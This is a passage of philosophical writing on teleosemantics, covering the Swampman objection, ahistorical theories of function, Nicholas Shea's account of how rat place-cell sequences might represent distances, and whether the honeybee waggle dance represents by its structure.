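All these theories make content depend partly on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference. Davidson thought the replica would mean nothing by its words and have no thoughts. It could not recognise his friends, for example, because it had never met them. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, and in *On Swampkinds* (1996) she explains that she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary history.

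Critics use Swampman as a counterexample to teleosemantics. In Papineau's version of the objection, it would be odd to deny that the replica can represent the swamp water as wet and the dry bank as attractive, since it behaves just like someone who does, even if it perhaps cannot think about his wife or Nelson's Column, with which it has had no contact. A frog made by lightning would likewise snap at flies and catch them as often as any other frog.

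Millikan replies that Swampman doesn't belong to any kind that psychology studies. She defines a *real kind* as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by examining a few. Humans form a real kind because they share an ancestry and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Davidson and Swampman form another because they have the same inner constitution. But apart from the kind *physical object*, no real kind includes both Swampman and people in general. If we expect him to salivate, it is because Davidson does, not because he has any connection to the human species. His organs also have no functions. Millikan sees nothing that would make thinking the function of his brain any more than making good soup for a cannibal.

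Shea finds this incomplete. Humans are physical objects as well as members of a species, so what we know about how people fall off cliffs would apply to Swampman too. Millikan has to show why generalisations about content depend on ancestry when those about falling do not. It is hard to see why they would, because anyone who credited him with Davidson's beliefs would predict Swampman's behaviour very well. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, also defends the thought experiment against Millikan. He argues that it illustrates how scientists reason, even if Swampman is not an example of a scientific kind.

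Papineau compares representation to water. Scientists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water. He thinks that philosophers and scientists have similarly discovered that representation involves a history of selection. On this view, Swampman, who has no such history, would show the outward signs of representation without representing anything.

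Schulte objects that the two cases differ. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't explain in the same way how a brain behaves now, because Swampman's brain behaves identically without that history. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, discusses the related charge that teleosemantic theories mistakenly use evolution to explain how present-day systems work.

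Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain properties occur together across its members, but need not explain how each member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop because of similar selective pressures, not because they inherited these abilities from a common ancestor. Representing systems also share several features. For instance, they typically recognise the same thing from varied stimuli and adjust their responses through learning. They too have evolved many times, and Papineau concludes that selection unites them. This is a good answer to Schulte, but Papineau makes a large concession in allowing that selective history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. A critic could accept his account of the kind and still say that Swampman has everything that makes representation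 useful in explaining behaviour.

Shea tries to show that history does contribute to the explanation. He imagines two swamp systems. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Then an accident inside Catcher makes it behave like Misser. We could say that it is failing to catch things because it misrepresents where they are going, or that it is succeeding at a new task. If neither system has a past, nothing favours either description, so there is no success or failure for content to explain.

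But a system can quickly acquire a history. Once a swamp macaque has grasped and eaten some grapes, those grapes help explain why it is alive and why it reaches as it does. If an injury then makes it reach 15 degrees to the right, that counts as a failure. A frog made by lightning could likewise acquire the function of catching flies through persistence alone, after a few meals had kept it alive. Recognising functions acquired this way is a considerable advantage over theories that recognise only evolutionary functions, which imply that a swamp creature might learn about its surroundings for a lifetime without representing anything.

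Shea accepts that the macaque's first reach has no content, even if a later reach is physically identical. He also limits his claim to simple systems like those in his case studies. He says the content of conscious states and ordinary beliefs may not depend on history, so Swampman might have thoughts from the moment of his creation. Shea's account therefore gives a definite answer about the lightning-made frog but leaves Davidson's original question open.

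### Functions without a past

Other philosophers keep functions but base them on how a system is organised now. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, concentrates on two of these theories. Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation. The system that controls body temperature, for example, receives feedback about its own state and acts to bring that state closer to a goal. For Schroeder, a state in a toad's brain represents prey if the brain regulates it so that it occurs when prey is present. Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the animal's inclusive fitness, roughly the reproductive success of the animal and its relatives. On his view, a state that directly guides action represents prey at a certain place if carrying information about prey there would contribute to the animal's fitness.

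Both theories depend on what would happen, so a full statement of either must specify the conditions. Hundertmark illustrates the choice of conditions with two examples. We ignore the wrapping when we call a sugar cube in cling film soluble, although the wrapped cube would not dissolve in water. But we take a knight's armour into account when we say that he is not vulnerable, although he would be if he took it off.

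Suppose we take the animal's actual body and surroundings into account. In complete darkness, a toad's brain could not correct a false signal about prey, so on Schroeder's theory the signal would lose its content. Yet people can have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. Nanay's theory has trouble with animals in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing they do affects their fitness. On his theory, they would have no action-guiding representations and so, by his own account of action, could not act, though they plainly do.

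The theories give sensible results if we instead ask what would happen under standard conditions, with healthy eyes, working muscles and enough light. But they then have to explain what makes these conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that conditions are standard when everything is working as designed, and that in organisms design comes from selection. Selection is part of an organism's history, so the theories again face the problem of Swampman, who has no such history.

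The argument would fail if someone could define standard conditions without mentioning the past. Millikan's paper suggests that this would be difficult. If "normal" means average, we need to know which creatures to average over. For a human being, the obvious group is the species, but membership in a species depends on descent, so Swampman has no such group. Averages may not help even with humans. The air, light and gravity at a testing ground for mechanical rabbits are all normal for people, but the testing ground is a bad place to find out what someone's thought of a rabbit is about.

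Shea objects to functions based on future benefit for different reasons. Almost any behaviour would help an animal survive given the right series of accidents, so there would be far too many functions. A benefit that has not yet happened also cannot explain why the animal behaves as it does now.

Hundertmark thinks defenders of ahistorical theories would do best to base functions on what a *type* of organ or animal tends to do. A toad in the dark would then keep its representations, because toads in general can see prey. But this approach requires sorting organs and animals into types without relying on descent, and Nanay gave up historical functions largely because he doubted that anyone could sort traits into types without circular reasoning.

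## How a rat's place cells come to represent distances

The frog's detector represents prey because its firing correlates with prey. A rat's hippocampus contains cells whose firing correlates with places in much the same way. Shea thinks that in the hippocampus, unlike in the detector, a relation between cells also represents a relation in the world.

### A cell for each place

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described *place cells* in 1971. Each cell fires when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's *place field*, and is mostly silent elsewhere. In a square box, one cell may fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. Together, a few dozen place cells indicate very accurately where the rat is.

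Suppose a rat learns that pulling a lever in the top right-hand corner brings food. The place cell for that corner can come to trigger the pull, so that the rat pulls the lever only there. This relies on a correlation between one cell and one place, and it would work just as well if the rat had no other place cells. Based on their tuning alone, place cells could be a collection of separate detectors, like the vervets' alarm calls.

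We could call two place cells "close" if their place fields are less than 20 cm apart. That gives a perfect structural correspondence, but only by the same method that worked for the pocket tokens. The physical arrangement of the cells doesn't help either, because cells that respond to neighbouring places need not be near one another in the hippocampus.

To cross a room to food, a rat needs more than place cells that fire at its present position, because those cells do not indicate where the food is or how to reach it. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples without Place Field Accumulation or Goal-Oriented Theta Sequences* makes the general point that, to navigate, an animal must also represent a destination elsewhere and work out a plausible path to it.

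### Firing together and firing in order

Shea is interested in *co-activation*, a relation between place cells. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, even when the rat is not in any of those places.

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found evidence of this in sleeping rats. They recorded 49 to 74 hippocampal cells at once in each of three rats while the rats slept, then while they looked for food in a box or on an X-shaped track, and then while they slept again. Each period lasted about 20 minutes. For every pair of place cells, they measured how strongly the two tended to fire within a tenth of a second of each other. They counted a pair as overlapping if the peaks of the two cells' place fields were less than 16 cm apart. In the rat on the track, 95 pairs overlapped and 719 did not.

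Pairs of cells with overlapping fields fired together while the rat was running, because it passed through both fields at about the same time. They also fired together more in the sleep after the run than in the sleep before it. Pairs with separate fields showed no such increase. The effect faded over the second sleep, with a time constant of about 12 minutes. Experience had apparently strengthened some connection between cells for neighbouring places, though perhaps not a direct one. The recorded cells were in CA1, an area where cells have few connections with each other, and Wilson and McNaughton thought the change was more likely to be in areas that send input to CA1.

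Their experiment concerned only pairs of cells, but later recordings showed that whole sequences of cells fire in the order of a route. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* describes two kinds of sequence. As a rat explores, its place cells fire in quick succession within each cycle of a brain rhythm called theta. When it sleeps or pauses, they fire in bursts that last tens to hundreds of milliseconds and accompany brief, fast oscillations called *sharp-wave ripples*. A burst that follows the order of places along a route the rat has already taken is called *replay*. Shea uses *preplay* for sequences that correspond to a route the rat is about to take, though some researchers reserve the word for sequences that correspond to places the animal has never visited.

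Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from up to 250 cells at once as four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a 2 m by 2 m arena with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between an unpredictable well and a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and moved the next day. A rat had to search for the unpredictable well but could then go straight back to the home well. In the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was different every time, so each trip home had a new combination of start and end points.

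When the rats paused, their place cells often fired in an order that traced a smooth path across the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster analysed 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and traced paths between 40 cm and 2 metres long. Sequences that occurred while the rat was away from home ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also matched the path the rat took next much better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat next went somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that path too, and the home well appeared in them less.

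Rats may even preplay a place they have seen but never entered. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which four rats ran up and down the stem of a T-shaped track while a barrier of wooden bars kept them out of its two arms. An experimenter then put food at the end of one arm, where the rats could see it, and the rats rested for at least an hour. Afterwards the researchers removed the barrier, recorded the order in which cells fired along each arm, and looked for the same order in the bursts from the rest period.

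They found it for the arm with the food in 7.4 per cent of 1,628 bursts, compared with the 4.9 per cent expected by chance. For the other arm, they found it in 4.4 per cent, close to the 4.2 per cent expected by chance. In a rest period before the rats had seen the track, neither arm had stood out. Once the barrier was gone, all four rats turned first towards the arm that had held the food.

The excess is about 40 bursts, and sequences ran away from the food as often as towards it, which one would not expect if the rats were only planning how to get there. Still, the result complicates the simplest account of co-activation, in which cells become linked because the rat has walked through their place fields one after the other. These rats had not yet done so. Other groups have reported such sequences even for places an animal has never seen, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues looked for these and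 did not find them.

### A race between two sequences

Shea supposes that a rat chooses a short route by comparing the lengths of its sequences. None of these recordings shows a rat making that comparison.

In a simplified example, a track has four places, *start*, *left*, *right* and *food*. Four straight runways join them into a ring, so a rat can get from start to food through either left or right. The rat has one place cell for each place. Exploration has linked the cells for the two ends of each runway, so when one fires while the rat is resting, the other fires after a short delay. We assume a delay of 1 millisecond per centimetre of runway, which is within the range Pfeiffer and Foster recorded.

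| Runway | Length | Delay between its two cells |
|---|---|---|
| start to left | 40 cm | 40 ms |
| left to food | 50 cm | 50 ms |
| start to right | 60 cm | 60 ms |
| right to food | 70 cm | 70 ms |

The rat pauses at the start, and two sequences begin:

- start, left, food takes 40 + 50 = 90 ms
- start, right, food takes 60 + 70 = 130 ms

The sequence for the left runway reaches the cell for food 40 ms sooner. If the rat follows whichever sequence finishes first, it walks 90 cm instead of 130. The delays stand in for the lengths of the runways, much as centimetres on a map stand in for kilometres, even though nothing in the rat's brain has measured a distance on the track.

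Modellers have proposed other ways of getting this result. In most of these models, activity starts at the cell for the rewarded place and spreads outwards through all the linked cells at once. The path along which it first reaches the cell for the rat's current position is the shortest. These models depend on the same relation, because activity spreads fastest between cells for places that are close together.

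Suppose that learning has gone wrong and the delay between the cells for left and food is 100 ms. The sequence through left takes 140 ms, so the rat goes right and walks 40 cm farther than it needed to. Every cell still fires in the right place, but the delay between two of them is wrong and would suit a runway of 100 cm. A map can contain the same kind of error when every town on it has the right name but two of them are too far apart.

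### Exploitable correspondences and exploited ones

Shea uses two definitions to separate cases like this from the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade. Take a structural correspondence between a relation V on the vehicles in a system S and a relation H on things in the world. It is an *exploitable structural correspondence* if and only if

- S's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and
- H, and the things that H relates, matter to S.

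In the example, the vehicles are the firings of the four cells, V is the delay between two firings, the things are the four places, and H is the distance between two places. Processing is *systematically* sensitive to V if the same relation has the same effect wherever it occurs. Here, a 50 ms delay between any two cells adds 50 ms to any sequence that includes it. If a relation comes in degrees, its effects must also vary with the degree in a regular way. They do in this case, since a 60 ms delay counts against a route a little more than a 50 ms delay. A brain would be sensitive to delays, but not systematically, if a 50 ms delay between one pair of cells made the rat turn left and the same delay between another pair made it groom itself.

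What matters to S depends on its task functions. Getting to the food is one of the rat's task functions, since the rat can do it from many starting points and returns partly because it found food there before. Distance matters to this function because a shorter route gets the rat to the food sooner and with less effort. Most of the other relations that the delays correspond to don't affect whether the rat gets fed.

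An exploitable correspondence can take work to create. If a rat's place cells were tuned to places but not yet linked to one another, they would already be useful to the rat, but there would be no exploitable structural correspondence in Shea's sense, because no suitable relation would hold among the vehicles. People sometimes build such relations on purpose. Someone who memorises a sentence whose words start with the initials of the first eight American presidents, in order, can work out that Van Buren came after Jackson, which they couldn't tell from the names alone.

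A system may be able to use a correspondence without ever using it to do anything that matters. Shea's other definition therefore adds a requirement about explanation. A structural correspondence I between V and H is an *unmediated explanatory structural correspondence*, or UE structural correspondence, if and only if

- I is exploitable, and
- the fact that I holds between particular vehicles and particular things plays an unmediated role in explaining how S performs its task functions, by way of an algorithm that the vehicles and V carry out.

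An algorithm is a procedure with definite steps. The rat's algorithm would be to start the sequences, wait until one reaches the cell for food, and follow that one. The clause about algorithms excludes cases in which a correspondence contributes to success from outside the system. For instance, an experimenter might read the delays from the rat's brain, work out which route is shorter, and close the door to the longer one. The correspondence would then help explain why the rat took the shorter route, but the rat's own processing would not have used it.

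In the example, the correspondence helps to explain both features of a task function, stability and robustness. The sequences led the rat to the food efficiently on earlier occasions, which helped to make going there a stable behaviour. The delays can also be added up in new combinations, so the rat can set off for the food from a place where it has never started before.

Shea holds that a UE structural correspondence is sufficient for content. If one exists between V and H, then when V holds between two vehicles, this represents that H holds between the two things they correspond to. So when the cell for left fires 50 ms before the cell for food, this represents that the two places are about 50 cm apart. Which places they are depends on the correlation between each cell and its place, which the rat uses when moving about.

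The delays need not match the distances perfectly. If the first two delays were 45 and 48 ms rather than 40 and 50, the rat would still go left, and the rough agreement between delay and distance would still explain why. The content is not perfectly precise either. The delays could represent absolute distances or only how the distances compare, and the cells could pick out places by their positions relative to landmarks. Where such contents explain the rat's performance equally well, Shea accepts that it is indeterminate which of them is represented.

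The philosopher Robert Rupert objects to giving success such a large role. In a 2021 commentary on Shea's book, he argues that cognitive science tries to explain why behaviour differs from chance, and that whether anyone would call the behaviour a success is usually incidental. In his example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely than others to write "lamp" when asked to list pieces of furniture. An explanation of this will probably involve representations, but the people have neither succeeded nor failed at anything. This is a serious difficulty if the theory is supposed to cover all of cognitive science, but it matters less for the rat. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats took much shorter paths to the home well than to the unpredictable one, and an explanation of that difference would have to involve distance even if nobody regarded a short path as a success.

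### Why a better match with light would not count

The word "unmediated" is there because the delays may match several relations involving the rat's surroundings. Shea considers differences in light intensity. Suppose a lamp hangs over the track, and the differences in brightness between the ends of the four runways happen to be exactly 40, 50, 60 and 70 units. The runways themselves are 43, 48, 61 and 66 cm long. The delays of 40, 50, 60 and 70 ms then match the differences in brightness perfectly and the distances only roughly. If the most accurate match determined content, the delays would represent differences in brightness.

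Shea rejects this because only the correspondence between delays and distance could help to explain the rat's efficient route directly. The rat reaches the food quickly because the route through left is short. A change in brightness does not make a walk longer or shorter. If the same change were spread over twice the distance, the rat would have to walk twice as far. The correspondence between delays and brightness could help to explain the efficient route only if we added that places on this track that differ more in brightness are also farther apart. That would make the explanation *mediated*, like the one that relied on the pattern on the frog's retina, though here the further link is a second correspondence, between brightness and distance. The correspondence between delays and distance needs no such addition, so it is the better candidate even though it is less accurate.

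What the delays represent therefore depends on the task. Imagine a nocturnal animal whose predators notice it when it moves suddenly from shade into light, and suppose it used the same delays to find the route with the least change in brightness. The match between the delays and changes in brightness would directly explain its survival, while a match with distance would explain it only to the extent that distance correlated with those changes. In this animal, the delays would represent changes in brightness rather than distance.

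The accuracy of a match still matters somewhat, because Shea also asks how a system's success would change if the correspondence became more or less exact. He applies this test only to relations that already matter to the system.

### Is the account circular?

Shea argues that the account isn't circular, although the name "exploitable" makes it seem to say only that a system can use the correspondences that are usable. The definition doesn't rely on that word, and mentions only systematic sensitivity and what matters to the system. The definition of a UE structural correspondence adds explanation, algorithms and task functions, and doesn't mention exploiting anything either. This is a good reply, because we could check each condition without first deciding what the cells represent. We could change the delays to test whether processing is sensitive to them. We could also test whether reaching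 the food is a task function by watching where the rat goes from different starting points and whether it keeps going there when the food stops.

Learning need not make the account circular. The links between cells may come to match distances while going to the food becomes a task function, and partly because of it, but two things can develop together without either being defined in terms of the other.

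The definition is more likely to be circular in its use of the word "algorithm". "Choose the shortest route" describes the rat's processing in terms of its content, which is what the definition is meant to supply. The account therefore needs a description of the same steps that leaves content out. In the example, the rat's brain starts several sequences and follows the one that first reaches the cell that was firing when the rat last ate. Whether the processing in a real hippocampus has a description as simple as this is an empirical question.

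### Choosing a route or keeping a memory

In 2018 Shea wrote that the evidence suggested rats plan routes with these sequences. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (2021). Their maze had eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. Four rats had to find the right arm by trial and error. They could then return to it for 4 to 15 rewards before the experimenters moved the reward without warning. Before every choice the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan.

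The replay before a choice had little to do with the choice. While the rats were searching, about a fifth of their replays of distant parts of the maze were of the previous goal, the arm that no longer gave a reward, compared with the one in eight expected if they replayed arms at random. They kept replaying this arm long after they had stopped visiting it more than the others. Two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to enter slightly more often than chance. The rats also replayed the correct arm at least as often before mistakes as before correct choices, and a statistical model that used the number of replays to predict whether a choice would be correct did little or no better than chance. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories of places that have been rewarding or that the rat has not visited for a while.

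They also suggest another explanation for results like those of Pfeiffer and Foster. Replay may feature the home well because the rat has reliably been rewarded there, and not because it is about to go there. In their own maze, replay of the current goal became consistently more frequent only after the rat had received about five rewards there. Past rewards could well explain why so many of Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences ended at home, but they less easily explain why the sequences also matched the rat's next path when it was heading elsewhere.

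The two tasks also differ in what the rat had to work out. In the eight-arm maze, it had to remember which arm to enter. There was essentially one way to get to each arm, so comparing the lengths of routes would not have helped. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that replay selects goals, but weaker evidence about whether sequences help a rat find its way to a goal it has already selected.

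Other evidence is mixed. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review, suggests that replay may train the brain's model of its surroundings and so improve later behaviour without determining the next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* treats replay as the reactivation of memories, although it notes that replay can run in reverse and can follow paths the animal has never taken. There is also causal evidence that ripples contribute to memory. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema in rats*, researchers gave four rats a brief electrical pulse at the start of each ripple during rest after training, which interfered with their usually rapid learning of new associations. But such a pulse disrupts a burst of activity regardless of the order in which the cells fire, so the experiment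 doesn't show that relations between the cells were important.

Rats might instead plan with theta sequences, which occur while they are moving. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, linked these sequences to where the rat was heading, and *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* reports a similar link. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples without Place Field Accumulation or Goal-Oriented Theta Sequences*, however, found that ripples quickly came to represent goals although theta sequences were not directed towards them. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials in a spatial memory task* did find differences between trials on which rats remembered correctly and those on which they did not, but on both kinds of trial the sequences increasingly represented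 the path ahead as the rats learned where the reward was.

If sequences of either kind guide the rat's next choice partly through how long they take, then the rat meets both of Shea's definitions and co-activation represents distance. If they guide the choice only through their order, the relation guiding the choice would be *fires next*, which would represent that one place adjoins another but not how far apart the two are.

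Structural content could survive even if replay never affects the next choice. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* proposes that replay builds a map of which way to go from each place to reach home, which the animal uses on later trips. The order of firing would then help to explain how the rat gets home, through an algorithm that takes many trials rather than a tenth of a second. Shea's definition sets no time limit. An explanation is mediated only if it relies on a further correspondence with something else in the world, so extra steps inside the brain don't make it mediated.

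The cells' firing would no longer represent distances if replay only kept the memory of each place from fading, because the same cells could then fire in a scrambled order with the same benefit. The cells would still represent places, because their firing correlates with those places. The order and delays of their firing would match the arena's layout as well as before but would represent nothing, just as the ordering of the vervets' calls by the height of the predators represents nothing.

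*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a goal that stays in one place even when the hippocampus is not working. A correspondence among place cells is therefore unlikely to explain success at such a task. A better test would use a goal that changes location, as Pfeiffer and Foster's did, and barriers that leave routes of clearly different lengths. Their arena had no barriers, and they left open whether the place-cell sequences would trace the best way around one. If experimenters could then lengthen the delay between two cells' firing without changing where either cell fires, Shea's account predicts that the rat would start avoiding the route between those two places.

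## Whether the honeybee dance represents by its structure

When a honeybee finds a good patch of flowers, she returns to the hive and dances in the dark on the vertical surface of a comb. She runs forward while waggling her body, circles back to where she began and runs again, tracing a figure 8. Other bees follow her and then fly out to look for the food. Shea denies that the dances represent anything through the match between dances and places, even though this match is much easier to see than the one between a rat's place cells and a room.

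*Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how the dance encodes the location of food. The angle between the waggling run and straight up equals the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. The duration of the run and the number of waggles are proportional to the distance to the food.

In their experiment, the food was 384 metres from the hive, 60° east of north. Suppose a bee dances for it in the morning, when the sun is 120° east of north. The food is 60° to the left of the sun, so her run points 60° to the left of straight up. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, gives the example of four waggles for 400 metres. On that scale, the bee would waggle about four times. A follower subtracts 60° from the sun's 120° to get 60° east of north,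 and flies nearly 400 metres that way. At midday, with the sun due south, a dance for the same food would point 120° to the left of straight up, and so slant downwards. Followers therefore have to know from experience where the sun is at each time of day.

Bringing nestmates to food is plausibly a task function of the dance. *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing* reports that colonies whose dances lacked information about direction recruited foragers less effectively.

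### One rule for every dance

Millikan has used the bee dance since 1984 to illustrate a general requirement on signs. A sign must belong to a system in which changes to the sign correspond to changes in what it is about. If a dance turns 10° farther from the vertical, the place it represents turns 10° farther from the sun. Writing D(θ) for the direction, measured from the sun, that a dance at angle θ represents,

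D(θ + 10°) = D(θ) + 10°,

and the same holds for a turn of any other size. Millikan calls a correspondence of this kind a *mapping rule*.

She uses this rule to exclude background conditions, such as the normal gravity that every frog's strike needs. *Introduction* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) gives the example of a beaver's tail slap, which represents danger rather than the oxygen that other beavers need to flee, because slaps vary with danger but not with oxygen.

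The rule also covers signs that no animal has used before. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84° to the vertical, a dance at that angle would represent food 84° from the sun. Millikan considers this productivity as genuine as that of language, which lets someone who understands "John is tall" and knows the name "Mary" understand "Mary is tall".

Her boldest claim is that the rule helps to explain why bees find food. Bees that follow a dance have evolved to turn its angle into a direction of flight, and in the past they reached nectar when the dance mapped onto the nectar's location according to the rule. In some passages she treats this mapping as the basic relation of representation, and uses functions only to explain how a sign can be false.

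### Two tables of distances

Shea argues that the mapping explains nothing here. He imagines two ways in which followers might react to the number of waggles. (In his example more waggles mean a shorter flight, the reverse of the real code, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

| Waggles | Flight under the rule | Flight under the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
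| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The middle column follows a simple rule, 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The right-hand column has the same distances in a jumbled order. Bees that used the right-hand column would find food just as often, provided that dancers waggled once for nectar at 75 metres, twice for nectar at 300 metres, and so on. Millikan's own theory holds that the followers' reactions determine a dance's content, so these bees' dances would represent the distances in the right-hand column.

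The list is also a mapping in Millikan's sense. Adding a waggle corresponds to an operation on distances that takes 75 metres to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100. This operation is strange, but she accepts that mapping rules can be strange. The recipe that worked for the tokens from a pocket guarantees that such an operation exists however we assign distances to dances, so its existence can't explain why either colony gets fed. The colonies get fed because when a bee waggled, say, three times, there was usually food at the distance to which followers of three waggles fly, which is a correlation between a type of dance and a type of place. The history of successful flights picks out one mapping from the many that exist, and that mapping summarises the correlations.

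Ryder and colleagues call this a friendly amendment, and it doesn't change the contents that Millikan assigns. She could also say that by "mapping" she always meant the real regularity connecting dances with nectar, which is how Shea thinks we should read her.

That reply leaves open whether bees use the orderliness of the real code. Shea thinks they don't, because a follower acts on a single dance. Her flight depends on the angle and waggles of that dance, and the angle of a neighbouring dance makes no difference. In Shea's words, "No two dances are ever considered together." Processing is therefore not sensitive to any relation between dances, and an exploitable structural correspondence requires that sensitivity. Observations of foraging fit this view. When a colony has two feeders at the same distance, one richer than the other, recruits arrive at the richer one in proportion to its share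 of the dancing, as expected if no recruit compares dances before choosing.

A single dance might itself have the relevant structure. Millikan counts the time and place of a dance among its parts, since the dance is about nectar available now in a certain direction from this hive. Shea replies that changing the time or place doesn't change the content in the way that changing the subject of a sentence does, and that followers are not sensitive to how much time separates two dances. The number of waggles and the angle do vary, but they don't combine as a subject and a predicate do. "Is tall" is neither true nor false by itself, whereas three waggles can be right about the distance even if the run points the wrong way.

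The angle of the run does not seem to be a better candidate. Straight up stands for the direction of the sun, the run stands for the direction of the food, and the angle between them stands for the angle between sun and food. But straight up is the same in every dance, so it works like the zero mark on a gauge. If it counted as a vehicle, an ordinary thermometer would also be a structural representation, because the gap between its zero mark and the top of its column stands for the difference between the temperature and zero.

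### Signs used one at a time

The rule still has advantages over the list, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced the term *organisation* for what the list lacks. In his example, Paul Revere's signal, one lantern meant that the British army was coming by land and two meant that it was coming by sea. Nothing about the difference between one lantern and two reflects the difference between land and sea, so this system is *nominal*. If the brightness of a lantern had stood for the size of the army, the system would have been organised.

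On Shea's definition, a family of signs is organised if a single systematic function gives the contents of the whole family, so that similar signs have similar contents. The vervets' alarm calls are nominal, not organised in this way. Shea credits Elisabeth Camp with the point that the vervets could equally well have had one call or thirteen, each with its own mechanism, whereas one mechanism in a bee responds to every dance.

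The signs in an organised system occur on different occasions and each guides behaviour by itself, whereas the parts of a structural representation contribute to the same episode of behaviour. Someone planning a walk, for example, uses the gap between two villages on a map, and so uses the marks for both villages. The parts need not occur at the same moment. A rat's place cells fire one after another, but if the rat compares routes as Shea supposes, the whole sequence contributes to one choice.

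Organisation is useful even without structural representation. The rule is more compact than the list because followers need only one mechanism instead of a separate entry for each number of waggles. The rule also extends to new cases. It would send a follower 50 metres for six waggles, but the list has no sixth entry. The list is also a mapping but doesn't extend to new dances, so the productivity that Millikan wanted to explain comes from a mechanism that treats all dances alike.

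Misreading a sign also matters less when the signs are organised. A bee that counts three waggles instead of two flies 100 metres instead of 150 under the rule, but 60 metres instead of 300 under the list. A follower that misreads the direction of the real feeder by 5° ends up only about 33 metres to one side of it.

Shea adds that organised representations are easy to compute with. If the firing rates of two neurons represent the numbers of items in two groups, a third neuron that adds the rates represents the total. Bees that follow a dance need a similar step to combine its angle with the position of the sun. But the relation between the first two neurons' rates doesn't itself represent anything, so the addition involves no structural representation. Shea thinks many cases that seemed important because of their structure are really cases of this kind of useful processing.

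### Gallistel's isomorphisms and the look-up table

Gallistel's requirement that an isomorphism be a functioning one doesn't separate these cases. Working out a compass direction from the sun and a dance seems to meet it, because the brain's calculation gives the same answer as turning through that angle outdoors. In a reply to Gallistel, Shea objects that "functioning isomorphism" covers two different things. In one, the steps of a computation correspond to relations in the world. In the other, the computation uses relations between stored items, as it would with a map. Only the second is structural representation, and Shea notes that Gallistel recognises a difference of this kind between how brains handle places and how they handle colours.

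Gallistel calls an isomorphism *indirect* if, as with his written numerals, it exists only by way of an interpretive code. The jumbled list illustrates Shea's objection that this lets in look-up tables. Let us order the numbers of waggles by how far they send a follower:

3, 1, 5, 4, 2.

This order matches the order of the distances (60, 75, 100, 150 and 300 metres) perfectly, but it would have matched whatever distances the list contained. We obtained the order from the bees' reactions, so it could hardly fail to fit them. Nothing in the bees responds to the order, because each entry in the list works without the others.

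Shea therefore requires that the relation between vehicles exist independently of how later processing reacts to them. The relation *more waggles than* meets this requirement, since four waggles are more than three whatever followers do. The real dance still doesn't represent by its structure, because followers don't use that relation.

### Recruits released in the wrong place

Shea says that his verdict applies to the dance as biologists standardly describe it, as a simple flying instruction. Gallistel and other researchers have since challenged that description. In the 2023 experiment, he and his colleagues caught recruits as they left the hive after following a dance, carried them to one of five distant sites, and tracked their flights by radar. None of the recruits had ever found food at the danced location.

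The design distinguishes following an instruction from heading for a location. The feeder was about 333 metres east and 192 metres north of the hive. If a recruit is released 600 metres due east of the hive and follows the instruction from there, she will arrive 933 metres east and 192 metres north of the hive, where there is no feeder. To reach the real one, she must fly 267 metres west and 192 metres north. The dance doesn't give her that course, but she could work it out by subtracting her own position from the feeder's if she had both on an inner map.

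The displaced recruits first flew roughly in the direction the dance indicated and then began to search. Depending on the release site, between 17 and 94 per cent of them came closer to the real feeder than to where the instruction would have taken them. At every site, more than half headed for the real feeder at some point in the search. Wang and colleagues conclude that recruits get a location from the dance as well as an instruction.

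This is good evidence, though not decisive. The three highest percentages came from sites east of the feeder, and the hive was also west of those sites, so bees drifting homewards would tend to approach the feeder. The researchers left the final straight flight home out of the analysis, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also tested bees that came from a distant hive and didn't know the area. None of these bees headed for the feeder from one site, but 38 per cent did from another by the same measure.

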